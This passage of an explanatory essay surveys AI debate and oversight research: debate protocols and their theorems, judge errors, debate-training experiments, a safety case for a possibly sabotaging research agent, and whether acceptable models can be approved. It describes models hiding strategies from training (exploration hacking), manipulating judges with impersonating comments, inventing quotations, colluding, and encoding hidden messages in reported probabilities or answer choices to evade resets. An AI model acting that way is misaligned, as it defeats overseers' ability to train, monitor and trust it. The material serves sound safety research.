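If Bob gives every sub-claim a probability of 0.9, whatever the results of the others, the outcome is 1 more than 99.9% of the time. Alice can then expect to gain about 0.4, because Bob's estimates for the tests contradict his estimate for the program. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. The rewards get much larger each round, so once an honest Alice catches Bob in an error, she gains more than she lost in all earlier rounds.

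These rules remove the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose Alice's false argument rests on 100 sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.99. Alice has to choose one and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she chooses at random and says it is too low, she gains 0.01 if the sub-claim is true and loses 0.99 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob also has to keep his estimates consistent from round to round, which is one reason the protocol lets his probability for one sub-claim depend on the results of earlier draws.

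Bob gives the false sub-claim a probability of 0.99, which is far from the truth. Calibration, which the first of Hubinger's four conditions depends on, compares an overseer's probabilities with what actually happens. Bob needs a weaker property, *indistinguishability*. On average over the questions, Alice must be unable to distinguish the true answers from random answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. So Bob doesn't need to know where the factors of RSA-2048 lie if Alice doesn't know either.

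However, Bob's estimates are only good enough against an Alice who cannot factor large numbers. If a later version learned to do so, she could choose the range that contains a factor and show that Bob's probability was badly wrong. Anyone else who used Bob's estimates to decide whether a model was safe would have no protection against errors that Alice could not notice.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists and that he need not be much more powerful than Alice. Their construction starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly corrects whatever error Alice could best exploit. But each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so nobody can carry out the construction, and training would have to find Bob another way.

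### Why an honest argument has to be stable

An honest Alice can also lose under these rules. Suppose her claim depends on 100 sub-claims all being true, and they are. Bob gives each one a probability of 0.97. If he treats them as independent, the probability that all of them are true is only about 5%, which appears to justify a low probability for her claim. Yet each of his estimates is off by only 0.03, so Alice gains little by pointing to any of them.

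To prevent this, the theorem requires honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion. If Bob's probability for every sub-claim is less than δ away from the truth, the resulting probability of the conclusion must be less than κδ away from the truth, where κ is less than 1 (the main theorem uses 1/2).

For example, suppose a claim needs the support of most of 99 published papers, and 66 support it. With δ at 0.1, Bob can reduce his probability for each of the 66 from 1 to just above 0.9. The conclusion then reverses only if at least 17 of them come out false in the random draw, which happens about once in 5,000 draws. That is far below the limit of 0.05, so the argument is stable. If only 50 papers support the claim, a single false result reverses the conclusion, and at least one occurs in more than 99% of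 draws.

Only completeness depends on stability. An unstable argument may lose even if its conclusion is true, so the company would lose some useful work. The protocol would still be safe, because Bob can defeat a false claim even when Alice's argument for it is unstable. His strategy doesn't rely on the conclusion surviving small errors.

Safety is harder to preserve if the company tries to make an unstable argument stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to stabilise an argument by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. But the vote adds little if the pieces share a flaw, as when safety studies rest on the same doubtful assumption or logs all come from the same faulty monitoring program. The argument would then look stable but could still lead to a false conclusion.

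The protocol cannot check whether evidence is independent, so someone has to establish this another way, perhaps by knowing how the logs were produced or by holding a further debate about it. Soundness doesn't require stability, but if developers use voting to get stability, soundness does require the evidence to be independent.

The theorem's bound on Bob's size is also very large, because it grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round. That number does not increase with n, but it depends on δ and on how quickly the full written argument grows. If that argument would take n² steps and δ is 0.1, the formula gives about 13,000 sub-claims per round, up to a constant factor. Taken literally, the bound on Bob's size then has thousands of digits. A much smaller trained Bob might be enough, but the theorem provides no evidence of this.

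### Checking sub-claims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a protocol in which Bob himself chooses a sub-claim at random, so he still needn't know which one is false. Alice loses immediately if her argument depends so heavily on a few sub-claims that a random check would probably miss the lie.

In the example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a paper she lied about is at least 17/66, or slightly over a quarter. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, she may be lying about just one, and Bob's chance can be as low as one in 50.

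The number ρ, called *fractional block sensitivity*, measures this difference for any kind of argument. Each sub-claim is given a weight of zero or more, and the weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of sub-claims whose answers would reverse the conclusion if they all changed. ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. When Alice names 66 papers, changing any 17 of them reverses the conclusion, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When she names 50, changing any one reverses it, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

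Bob chooses each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would reverse it, so those answers together have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least 1/ρ.

Deciding whether a particular paper supports the claim may require its own debate. Alice then divides that question into 99 smaller ones, Bob picks one, and they repeat this until they reach a question that a person can answer. If this takes d steps, a single run catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1/64 when ρ is 4 and d is 3. Bob would probably miss the lie in one run, but 293 runs would catch it with 99% probability, with one human judgement per run. The full argument ends in 99³, or 970,299, questions for a person to answer. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one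 human judgement in total, but Bob would have to look through all of those questions himself.

The following figures are for three steps, with 99 sub-claims each time and ρ rounded up to a whole number.

| Sub-claims Alice says are true | Lies needed to reverse the conclusion | ρ | Runs for a 99% chance of catching her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 10 | 4,603 |
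| 60 | 11 | 6 | 993 |
| 66 | 17 | 4 | 293 |
| 99 | 50 | 2 | 35 |

With the narrowest majority, checking all 125,000 bottom-level questions on which Alice's argument depends would take less work than checking at random. A slightly larger majority makes random checks far more efficient.

The chance of missing a lie also falls very quickly with extra runs. With ρ equal to 4 and three steps, 1,463 runs would reduce it to below one in ten billion, the server company's limit for a single input. That is only five times as many runs as are needed for a 99% chance of catching the lie. The calculation assumes that the people who answer the final questions never make a mistake, an assumption that matters far more when the limit is one in ten billion than when it is one in a hundred.

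If Alice tries to obfuscate, she exceeds the limit on ρ. Her argument that RSA-2048 is prime divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The argument fails if any one of those claims is wrong, so its ρ is 1,000. If the limit is 4, she loses at once. She would also lose if she used this argument for a number that really was prime, so she would need a less sensitive argument to show that it was.

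### Why no protocol can search much faster

Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of human judgements needed. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d steps. Bob and the judge together then need at least 0.98ρ^d judgements to reach the right verdict with 99% probability. For 66 papers out of 99 and three steps, that means at least 58 judgements. Their protocol uses several times as many, but the number grows with ρ^d in the same way.

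The narrow majority example shows why. Suppose all 50 papers that Alice names support her claim, and Bob and the judge examine only five. However they choose the five, the chance of examining a paper averages one in ten, so at least one paper has a chance no higher than that. Now suppose that this paper does not support the claim and everything else is the same. The claim is then false, but at least nine times out of ten Bob and the judge see the same things as before. They can't rely on Alice's replies to tell the two cases apart, because she can give the same replies in both.

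This argument depends on being able to change any one answer without changing the others. That requires human judgement to be a "black box", meaning that Bob and the judge can ask for answers but know nothing about how the answers are connected. The questions at the bottom of the debate must also all be different. If 99 sub-claims depended on the same question, one answer would settle all of them.

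When the answers follow a known pattern, a lie about one may conflict with the others. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, a single model can prove its conclusion to a judge who asks for only one of them. A low-degree polynomial is a formula whose values at some points restrict its values at others, and a database can be rewritten in this form. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could know human judgement so completely, but they hope that weaker knowledge about it might also help.

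A judge can also check a single model without an opponent if the model's argument is robust. Suppose the conclusion would stay the same if up to 1% of the human answers changed. To support a false conclusion, the model must then lie about more than 1% of the answers, and checking 459 of them at random would find a lie with 99% probability. But the model might change the answers it reports once it knows which ones the judge will check. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore require the model to commit to its answers in advance and to prove that it asked the right questions.

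They want to avoid debate because it assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. Their own method treats all answers as equally important and requires the whole computation to be specified at the start, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice can decide how to divide each question when she reaches it. A check chosen from all 99 papers would expose a false claim 17% of the time, compared with 26% if Bob chooses it from the 66 that Alice says support the claim.

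In the new protocol, Bob calculates weights and makes random choices, which an ordinary program could do. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) argues more generally that if the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, the debate reduces to an argument by a single model with the same guarantees.

### What the stronger guarantees add

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over questions. If the conditions of the theorem hold and training goes as intended, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4δ of the questions correctly, which is more than 96% when δ is 0.01. The theorem doesn't restrict which questions she gets wrong. If one question in 1,000 concerns a forged order, Alice could lie about every such question and still meet the guarantee.

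The new protocol provides a worst-case guarantee. For any question, if Alice's answer is false, a single run catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so she gains nothing by saving her lies for rare questions. This is closer to what an acceptability guarantee needs, but it applies only to questions that the company puts through enough runs of the debate.

The theorems also differ in what they assume about the players. Prover-estimator debate relies on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response. A strategy that does well against one version of Alice may do badly against another, so Bob has to keep adapting as training changes her. In the new protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both players. It works whatever the other player does, so Bob can follow the same instructions throughout training. Li and colleagues expect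 this to make training more stable, a practical advantage relevant to the view in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that learning should be central to the study of oversight.

Even when the verdict is correct, Alice may be able to use the debate to convey unrelated information. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examined doubly-efficient debate with uncertain human judgements, where Alice reports a probability at every step. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these reports, so Alice can shift them slightly to encode the information. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of steps without affecting who wins. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over several steps, which limits this method but not all others.

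In the server company's case, M could therefore win every debate honestly and still pursue its own aim. For example, it could choose which true statements to make so that the operators gradually trusted it with more access. A theorem about correct verdicts does not prevent this behaviour. Whether the behaviour is unacceptable depends on what the company has forbidden.

### Which arguments are insensitive enough

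Arguments that weigh a large body of evidence suit the new protocol well. Researchers who combine many studies often repeat their analysis, leaving out one study at a time, to check that no single study decides the result. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to require this kind of robustness wherever an argument relies on fuzzy human judgement, because an argument that one doubtful judgement could overturn is suspect anyway.

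But sensitivity multiplies at every step, so a long argument can be checked in a few runs only when the evidence for each claim greatly exceeds what the claim needs. With ρ equal to 4, a single run has about a one in a million chance of catching a lie in a ten-step argument. Even unanimous support for a claim that needs a majority only reduces ρ to about 2, which raises the chance to about one in 1,000. If the claim needs the support of just 10 papers and all 99 support it, ρ is 1.1, and the chance is better than one in three.

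Mathematical proofs, contracts and computer programs are often much more sensitive. One invalid step can ruin a proof, and misplaced commas in contracts and laws have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. For an argument with 1,000 essential steps, ρ is 1,000. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle such an argument if human judgement on each step is clear and Alice can write it out in full.

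Claims about a model's behaviour can be very insensitive or very sensitive. Suppose Alice divides the server model's work into ten million situations. To argue that M behaves unacceptably in at least one, she only has to name it. Her conclusion then depends entirely on that situation, so ρ is 1 and Bob knows what to check. If she argues instead that M behaves acceptably in every situation, all ten million sub-claims must be true, so ρ is ten million. More evidence about each situation doesn't help, because a lie about any one would still reverse the conclusion.

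Allowing for a few failures reduces ρ, but not by enough. If the company tolerates failures in one situation in a million, Alice's conclusion is false only if she is lying about at least 11 of the ten million situations, so ρ is about 900,000. Bob would need millions of random checks to be confident of catching her, because checking M's behaviour in random situations is the same as testing. To do better, Alice has to argue from how M works instead of listing situations, with enough separate evidence that no single mistake could overturn her conclusion.

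## From a sound debate protocol to an acceptable trained model

The theorems about debate describe what happens when both debaters play well. Developers can reward a model for winning debates, but training may settle on a worse strategy, and a model that has learned honest play may abandon it after release. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate training.

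Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe rests on five premises:

- The debate protocol rewards correct answers.
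- Training explores enough strategies to find the best ones.
- The human judgements behind the verdicts are accurate enough.
- Training continues after release, so the model's behaviour doesn't drift.
- The setting is *low-stakes*, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, so an honest mistake counts against the agent, although Hubinger would call it acceptable.

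### Whether training finds honest play

Proofs support the premise about the protocol, but they leave a gap in prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch uses. Alice can change the meaning of a word between sub-claims. Suppose she argues that the server company could recover from a disk failure because M backed up every database last night and the company can restore any database that has a backup. The first claim is true if "backup" means any copy, and the second is true if it means a tested copy. A judge who sees only one of the claims will accept it. Protocols that punish a debater for inconsistency between sub-claims avoid this problem, and Buhl and colleagues hope someone can combine the two approaches.

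Even with a perfect protocol, training can reward only what the debaters try. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids a strategy because training would reward and so reinforce it. For example, M might know that job numbers in the logs expose faked backups but never mention them when it plays Bob. An *exploration guarantee* would be evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried.

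Nobody knows how to get a robust guarantee of this kind. One idea is to take many answers from a trusted model and keep the best. If that answer earns more reward than the trained model does, the trained model could have done better. But a weaker trusted model can reveal only strategies it can find itself. Another idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. However, the recursion problem arises here too, because Bob is usually a copy of the same model. If he avoids the same arguments as Alice, her reward will hardly fall even if she was holding back.

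Buhl and colleagues still prefer this research to a direct search for scheming, because developers can measure unclaimed reward without defining scheming. They acknowledge that training may fail in other ways, such as getting stuck on a mediocre strategy. They note that computers can quickly find the best play in games small enough for every strategy to be listed, but this is weak evidence that training a large network will avoid getting stuck.

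### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Earlier theorems also assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues drop this assumption. In each round, Alice answers a question and argues for her answer, Bob argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the true answer.

Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and Alice has two arguments. One is decisive whatever Bob says, while with the other the verdict follows whatever Bob argues. She doesn't know which argument is which, so she keeps an answer and an argument until she loses, then tries another combination. If Bob always attacks, she loses 1.5 times on average before finding the right combination. If Bob always agrees with her, she has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and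 the weak argument, in which case she wins every round and never corrects herself.

If developers score Bob by how often he loses in the worst case, an agreeable Bob can look optimal, because an Alice with decisive arguments beats every possible Bob. Lechner and colleagues therefore count a loss against Bob only if he could have won that round. They call this score *regret*, and the number of wrong answers can't exceed Alice's regret plus Bob's.

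Even regret doesn't ensure that the debaters learn. In another example, the judge always reveals the answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. The answer to every other question is no, but Alice has to guess which of two arguments will survive Bob's attack. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake, because they learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it, but opposed debaters may be wrong half the time. Alice can't avoid losing half the rounds if only ordinary questions come up, so guessing afresh at the special question every time doesn't make her worst case any worse, and it counts as optimal.

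The paper's claim that learning is impossible for opposed debaters in cases like this is too strong. An Alice who remembered the special answer would do equally well in the worst case and make at most one mistake. So the example shows that a worst-case score permits bad learning, and developers could respond by also rewarding good play in easier cases. Making the debaters cooperate instead would be riskier, because two copies of M with a hidden objective might work together to protect it.

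### When the judge is wrong

The safety case depends on accurate human judgement and on an accurate imitation of it, because a model that simulates human judgement decides the training debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, but they worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that many people share. Developers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but accuracy there may not carry over to questions without known answers. Nobody has established how low the error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

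A few misjudgements can do a surprising amount of harm. Suppose M may have faked a backup, and if so, the only proof is in one of 20 log files. In every round, Alice answers yes or no to whether M has faked a backup, and the debaters show the judge two files. The judge says yes on seeing the proof and no otherwise. If the judge makes no mistakes, ten rounds are enough to cover all the files. If Alice alternates between yes and no until the answer is known, she makes at most five mistakes, and no fixed strategy guarantees fewer.

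If the judge may overlook the proof up to k times, the debaters can't rule out a file until the judge has looked at it k+1 times.

| Times the judge may overlook the proof | Looks needed at each file | Rounds needed | Mistakes Alice may make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 110 | 55 |

If d is the number of mistakes under a faultless judge, the total is d(k+1), so each error the judge might make adds another d mistakes. Even if the judge makes no errors, as when no file contains proof, the debaters still need 110 rounds to be sure. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the right answer after each round, a wrong answer in the feedback adds only about one mistake.

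Lechner and colleagues prove that the damage also grows in proportion to dk when debaters can choose at random, and that cooperating debaters can keep it to an average of 16dk. Their lower limit, dk − 1/4, is too high for their own example. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, a learner who answers no until proof appears, and shows each pair of files 11 times, makes about 30 mistakes on average when k is 10, but the formula gives a minimum of 49.75. The correct lower limit is still proportional to dk.

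The judge in this example errs exactly when it matters most, so the example doesn't refute the claim that random errors average out. But errors at random times can also prevent learning if they all favour the same answer. Suppose correct judging gives a verdict that matches the true answer three times in four. Alice can then follow the majority of past verdicts and expect fewer than nine mistakes, however long the debate runs. If the judge also rules for the false answer in a random third of rounds, only half of all verdicts match the truth. Alice then learns nothing from them and is wrong half the time indefinitely.

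Zhang and colleagues allow for human error in a simpler setting, where one person checks one model's claim. A false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, which depends on the check, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim therefore passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person repeats the check, rejecting the claim at the first failure and accepting it after enough passes in a row.

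Suppose q is 0.9 and she wants to accept at most 1% of false claims. She needs 44 passes if she never slips, and 49 if she slips on one check in ten. Slips do much more harm to true claims, because the theorem assumes she performs every check correctly. If she slips on one check in ten, she has only a 0.6% chance of completing 49 checks without a slip. To be sure of accepting 95% of true claims, she can slip only about once in 1,000 checks, even if the model always answers adequately.

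The value of c has to hold whatever the model writes. If a model learned to phrase its answers so that people misread them, c would fall and the 1% limit would no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach with models in place of people, so their results don't show how often people make mistakes.

### Experiments with human and model judges

In early experiments on QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long passages, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. Later work had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported gains when debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found smaller gains or none when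 the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting the passage rather than exposing bad reasoning.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges who could see everything. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In debate, a critic (another copy of the strong model) first agreed or disagreed with the answer. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the strong model defended its answer alone. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones.

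| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Where debate worked, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. One good objection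 was enough, since rebuttals made no measurable difference.

The safety case depends on models learning from the verdicts, and none of these models did. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the judge read Alice's solution and rewarded her if it looked correct. In debate training, Bob, played by the same model as Alice, wrote a short critique before the judge decided, and he gained whatever reward Alice lost. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results.

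Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference after the peak matters more, because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop, so they need training that doesn't get worse if they continue. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she had learned to manipulate the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

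But Bob didn't become honest. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. With a limit, he still rarely conceded by the end of training, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Against a weaker judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Giving Alice an extra turn to reply made that judge more reliable, although she also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

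For the safety case, this means debate can improve one player's answers without reaching the honest play that the theorems describe. About 40% of the way through training, neither player was clearly improving against the other's earlier versions, which suggests that training had settled but not that it had found the best strategies. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. He improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions. Debate relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood, which was often not the case with this judge.

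They also told Alice to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction. This is somewhat reassuring, but they call it a mild test. A model that follows a bad instruction may have no motive to resist training, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a model that hides its best arguments to keep them from being reinforced.

Other results are less favourable. Kenton and colleagues describe parallel work from 2026 by Wells and others, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. In an experiment by Gould and others, adding a critic helped, but optimising it brought little further improvement.

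These training experiments used model judges, which may be a poor guide to how people would respond. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference described in its title and tests panels of several judges as a possible remedy. If the difference holds generally, it seriously weakens a safety case that relies on a simulated human judge, because training would teach debaters to persuade a judge that doesn't revise its judgments as a person would.

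### Why a small error rate can be enough

Even if training produces a model that is nearly always right, the model could change after release. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues would keep running debates on every answer and action, and retrain the model at regular intervals, so that it stays under the same training pressure as conditions change. This method fails if the updates are too infrequent or if the model can switch them off. It also corrects the model only after it has acted, which is why the argument depends on the low-stakes premise.

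Let h be the most harm a single decision can do, u the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. If the reward were perfect, the model's total shortfall compared with an aligned model would grow no faster than hu√T. If the reward leaves a share e of decisions wrong, the shortfall also includes heT.

For example, suppose h is $100, u is 100 and e is 1%. Ignoring constant factors, being out of date costs an average of $10 per decision over a million decisions and $1 over a hundred million. The remaining errors cost $1 per decision in both cases. A company can decide whether the model's work is worth these costs. The calculation doesn't help if one decision can destroy the company, because h is then the value of the whole company.

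Buhl and colleagues make the argument for their research agent by counting bad actions. They assume every error is a deliberate step towards sabotage. If sabotaging a research paper takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run, the agent can't succeed.

This argument requires a limit on errors within each run, not just a low average error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, there is almost no chance of 50 in one run. But an agent could behave perfectly in four runs and take all 50 bad actions in the fifth, and its average would still be 1%. The company also resets the data centre to stop runs from cooperating, because otherwise the agent could spread the 50 actions over several runs.

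When an act is irreversible, a single error is enough to cause damage that retraining can't undo. At an error rate of 1%, at least one error in 1,000 independent decisions is almost certain.

For such high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating and training on the model's proposed actions before it carries any out. The company could then catch a proposed deletion in time. Generating many candidate actions might reduce the harm further. They think this approach could replace training after release, but would only partly make up for the setting not being low-stakes. The approach can't stop a bad action that the judge would approve.

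They also hope that the work on exploration will help. A method for finding contexts in which a model would answer differently could supply training situations that closely resemble deployment, much as Adv's pseudo-inputs are supposed to do. People may also be less likely to misjudge very harmful actions, in which case the remaining errors would mostly be minor. That is plausible for honest mistakes, but a malign model would search for harmful actions that people misjudge. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in these ideas, and they see more immediate value in using early systems for safety research in carefully restricted, low-stakes settings.

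### Side effects of an honest debate

Even a model that never gives a wrong answer has some freedom in how it argues. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame. The debate is about safety, so a correct verdict doesn't limit what the judge comes to believe about the cause.

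The choice among correct answers can also carry a message. Suppose the company asks M to name one damaged backup, and 40 are damaged across two sites. M can name one from the first site to mean yes or one from the second to mean no, and its answer is correct either way. Even a random choice reveals some information. If 30 of the 40 are at one site, it will come from that site three times in four, so the answer is evidence of where most of the damage is.

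Alice's trick of slightly shifting her reported probabilities in doubly-efficient debate conveys information much more slowly. By Holland and colleagues' theorem, the information conveyed per step grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift quadruples the number of steps she needs. K measures how strongly the conclusion depends on human judgement. When K is 1, their guarantee that she can shift her reports with little effect on the verdict covers shifts below 1/2,400. At that size, revealing most of a yes-or-no secret would take about six million steps, up to a constant factor.

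If Bob can challenge errors that persist over a window of 10,000 steps, he can expose shifts of 1/15,000 or more. If Alice makes such shifts, she wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of debates. Shifts too small for Bob to expose would need about 39 times as many steps to reveal the same secret. However, these challenges give the judge more to check.

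Side effects matter even in the low-stakes setting, because the research agent's papers leave the data centre and survive the reset. If a later run reads those papers, true statements in them could carry instructions from the earlier run. The agent could then spread its sabotage over several runs, which the reset was supposed to prevent.

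## Whether a demonstrably acceptable model can be found

Debates and audits help a company reject dangerous models, but condition 4, which Hubinger considers the most critical, requires that the company can also find a demonstrably acceptable model to release. The overseer can reject a model because of doubts about it, but has to be nearly certain that a model is acceptable before approving it.

### How much evidence approval takes

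Suppose the overseer initially assigns a 5% probability to M behaving unacceptably, and the company, more lenient than before, would accept 0.1%. The overseer needs no evidence to reject M, because its initial probability is 50 times the limit. To approve M, it must raise the odds in M's favour from 19 to 1 to 999 to 1. Dividing 999 by 19 gives about 53, so the overseer needs evidence that is about 53 times as likely if M is acceptable as if M is unacceptable.

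If every acceptable model passes an inspection, no more than about one in 53 unacceptable models may pass it. Under the company's usual limit of one in a million, no more than about one in 53,000 may pass.

The inspection doesn't have to pass every acceptable model. It could pass only one in 100, perhaps because the others are too complicated to follow, as long as it passes no more than one unacceptable model in 5,300. The risk that a released model is unacceptable would still be 0.1%, but the company would have to train about 105 models to get one it could release. That may be too expensive, and the model also has to be competitive with those built without such safeguards.

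Several weak audits can together provide strong evidence. If good models always pass an audit and bad ones pass 42% of the time, as they did with the best tool in AuditBench, each clean result multiplies the odds that a model is good by 2.4, and five independent results would be enough. But repeated audits tend to miss the same faults. If one bad model in 50 can pass every audit the company knows how to carry out, the odds can never improve by more than a factor of 50, and M never quite reaches even the lenient limit.

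Good behaviour may be especially weak evidence that a model is acceptable. In his essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, Joe Carlsmith notes that scheming models try to behave just like safe ones. If they succeed, even a long record of good behaviour is almost no evidence against scheming.

Carlsmith still expects a lot from studying behaviour in combination with other methods. He is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him, although the friend has never had the chance. Developers can also test an AI system in far more situations than anyone could arrange for a person. He thinks it may not be that hard to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a person to refuse an option to take over the world. That would be an achievement, but it is a lower standard than one in a million.

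Hubinger also considers having the company train several models and act only when all of them agree, so that one acceptable model is enough to block an unacceptable act. If each of three models has an independent 5% chance of being unacceptable, the chance that all three are unacceptable is 1 in 8,000. However, models trained in the same way are likely to share faults. If the training method has a 1% chance of making all three unacceptable, the combined risk is at least 1%.

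### Why willingness to be inspected is not enough

Hubinger expects acceptable models to be fairly easy to find if acceptable acts are easy to recognise and reduce performance only slightly. An acceptable model should also cooperate with inspection. But it may be unable to explain how it works, and a deceptive model would also offer an explanation, perhaps a clearer one. The overseer therefore needs facts about M that a bad model could not imitate. Hubinger thinks the scheme should mostly work, with a few caveats, if M can reveal such facts without becoming much worse or much harder to find. If no method allows this, he thinks the scheme is unlikely to work.

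A more intelligent overseer would not necessarily have these facts. The Arbital entry *Informed oversight* explains that an agent can have difficulty overseeing a less intelligent one. In Christiano's example, a model asked for an original story might plagiarise one from an obscure book. The model has the source, but the overseer might have to search every book to find it and would reward the copy in the meantime.

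### Knowing everything the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define an overseer without this weakness. His definition compares the overseer's beliefs with M's. People learn the overseer's beliefs by asking it questions and taking its answers at face value. M's answers may be deceptive, so Christiano instead counts every belief that any reasonable method would attribute to M.

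Asking M is one such method. Another is to assume that M is pursuing some aim and infer its beliefs from what it does. If the server model never puts a backup on disk 7, an observer who assumes it is trying to keep backups safe might conclude that it believes disk 7 is failing, whatever it reports. A method is reasonable only if it doesn't itself do the hard work of finding what it attributes to M. For example, nobody should credit a program that answers "yes" to everything with a proof of a difficult theorem.

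Let E stand for an observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for M's. From that observer's point of view, the overseer *epistemically dominates* M if, for every bounded quantity X:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here Φ is any suitably simple fact about what the overseer and M believe. The equation means that, whatever the observer learns about their beliefs, her best estimate of X equals the estimate she expects from the overseer.

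For example, suppose the overseer puts the chance of a damaged backup at 1%, and the observer then learns that M puts it at 30%. If the overseer dominates M, the observer keeps her estimate at 1%, because she trusts the overseer to have taken account of everything useful that M knows. If she raises her estimate to 10%, she thinks M may know something the overseer has missed.

No fixed overseer could dominate every computation. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, each matched to the computation it judges and ideally only slightly more powerful than it. The family is *ascription universal* if every overseer dominates the computation it judges. If M then designed a computer with a working back door, its overseer would know about the back door too. M could still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to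 be true.

### Objections to the definition

Dominance depends on who is judging. The server company's engineers might trust their overseer over M, while customers who know different things might not. Taken strictly, the definition also requires the overseer to know everything the observer knows, even a random number she has just thought of. Christiano thinks this dependence on the observer is an artefact of his approach and hopes for a better definition.

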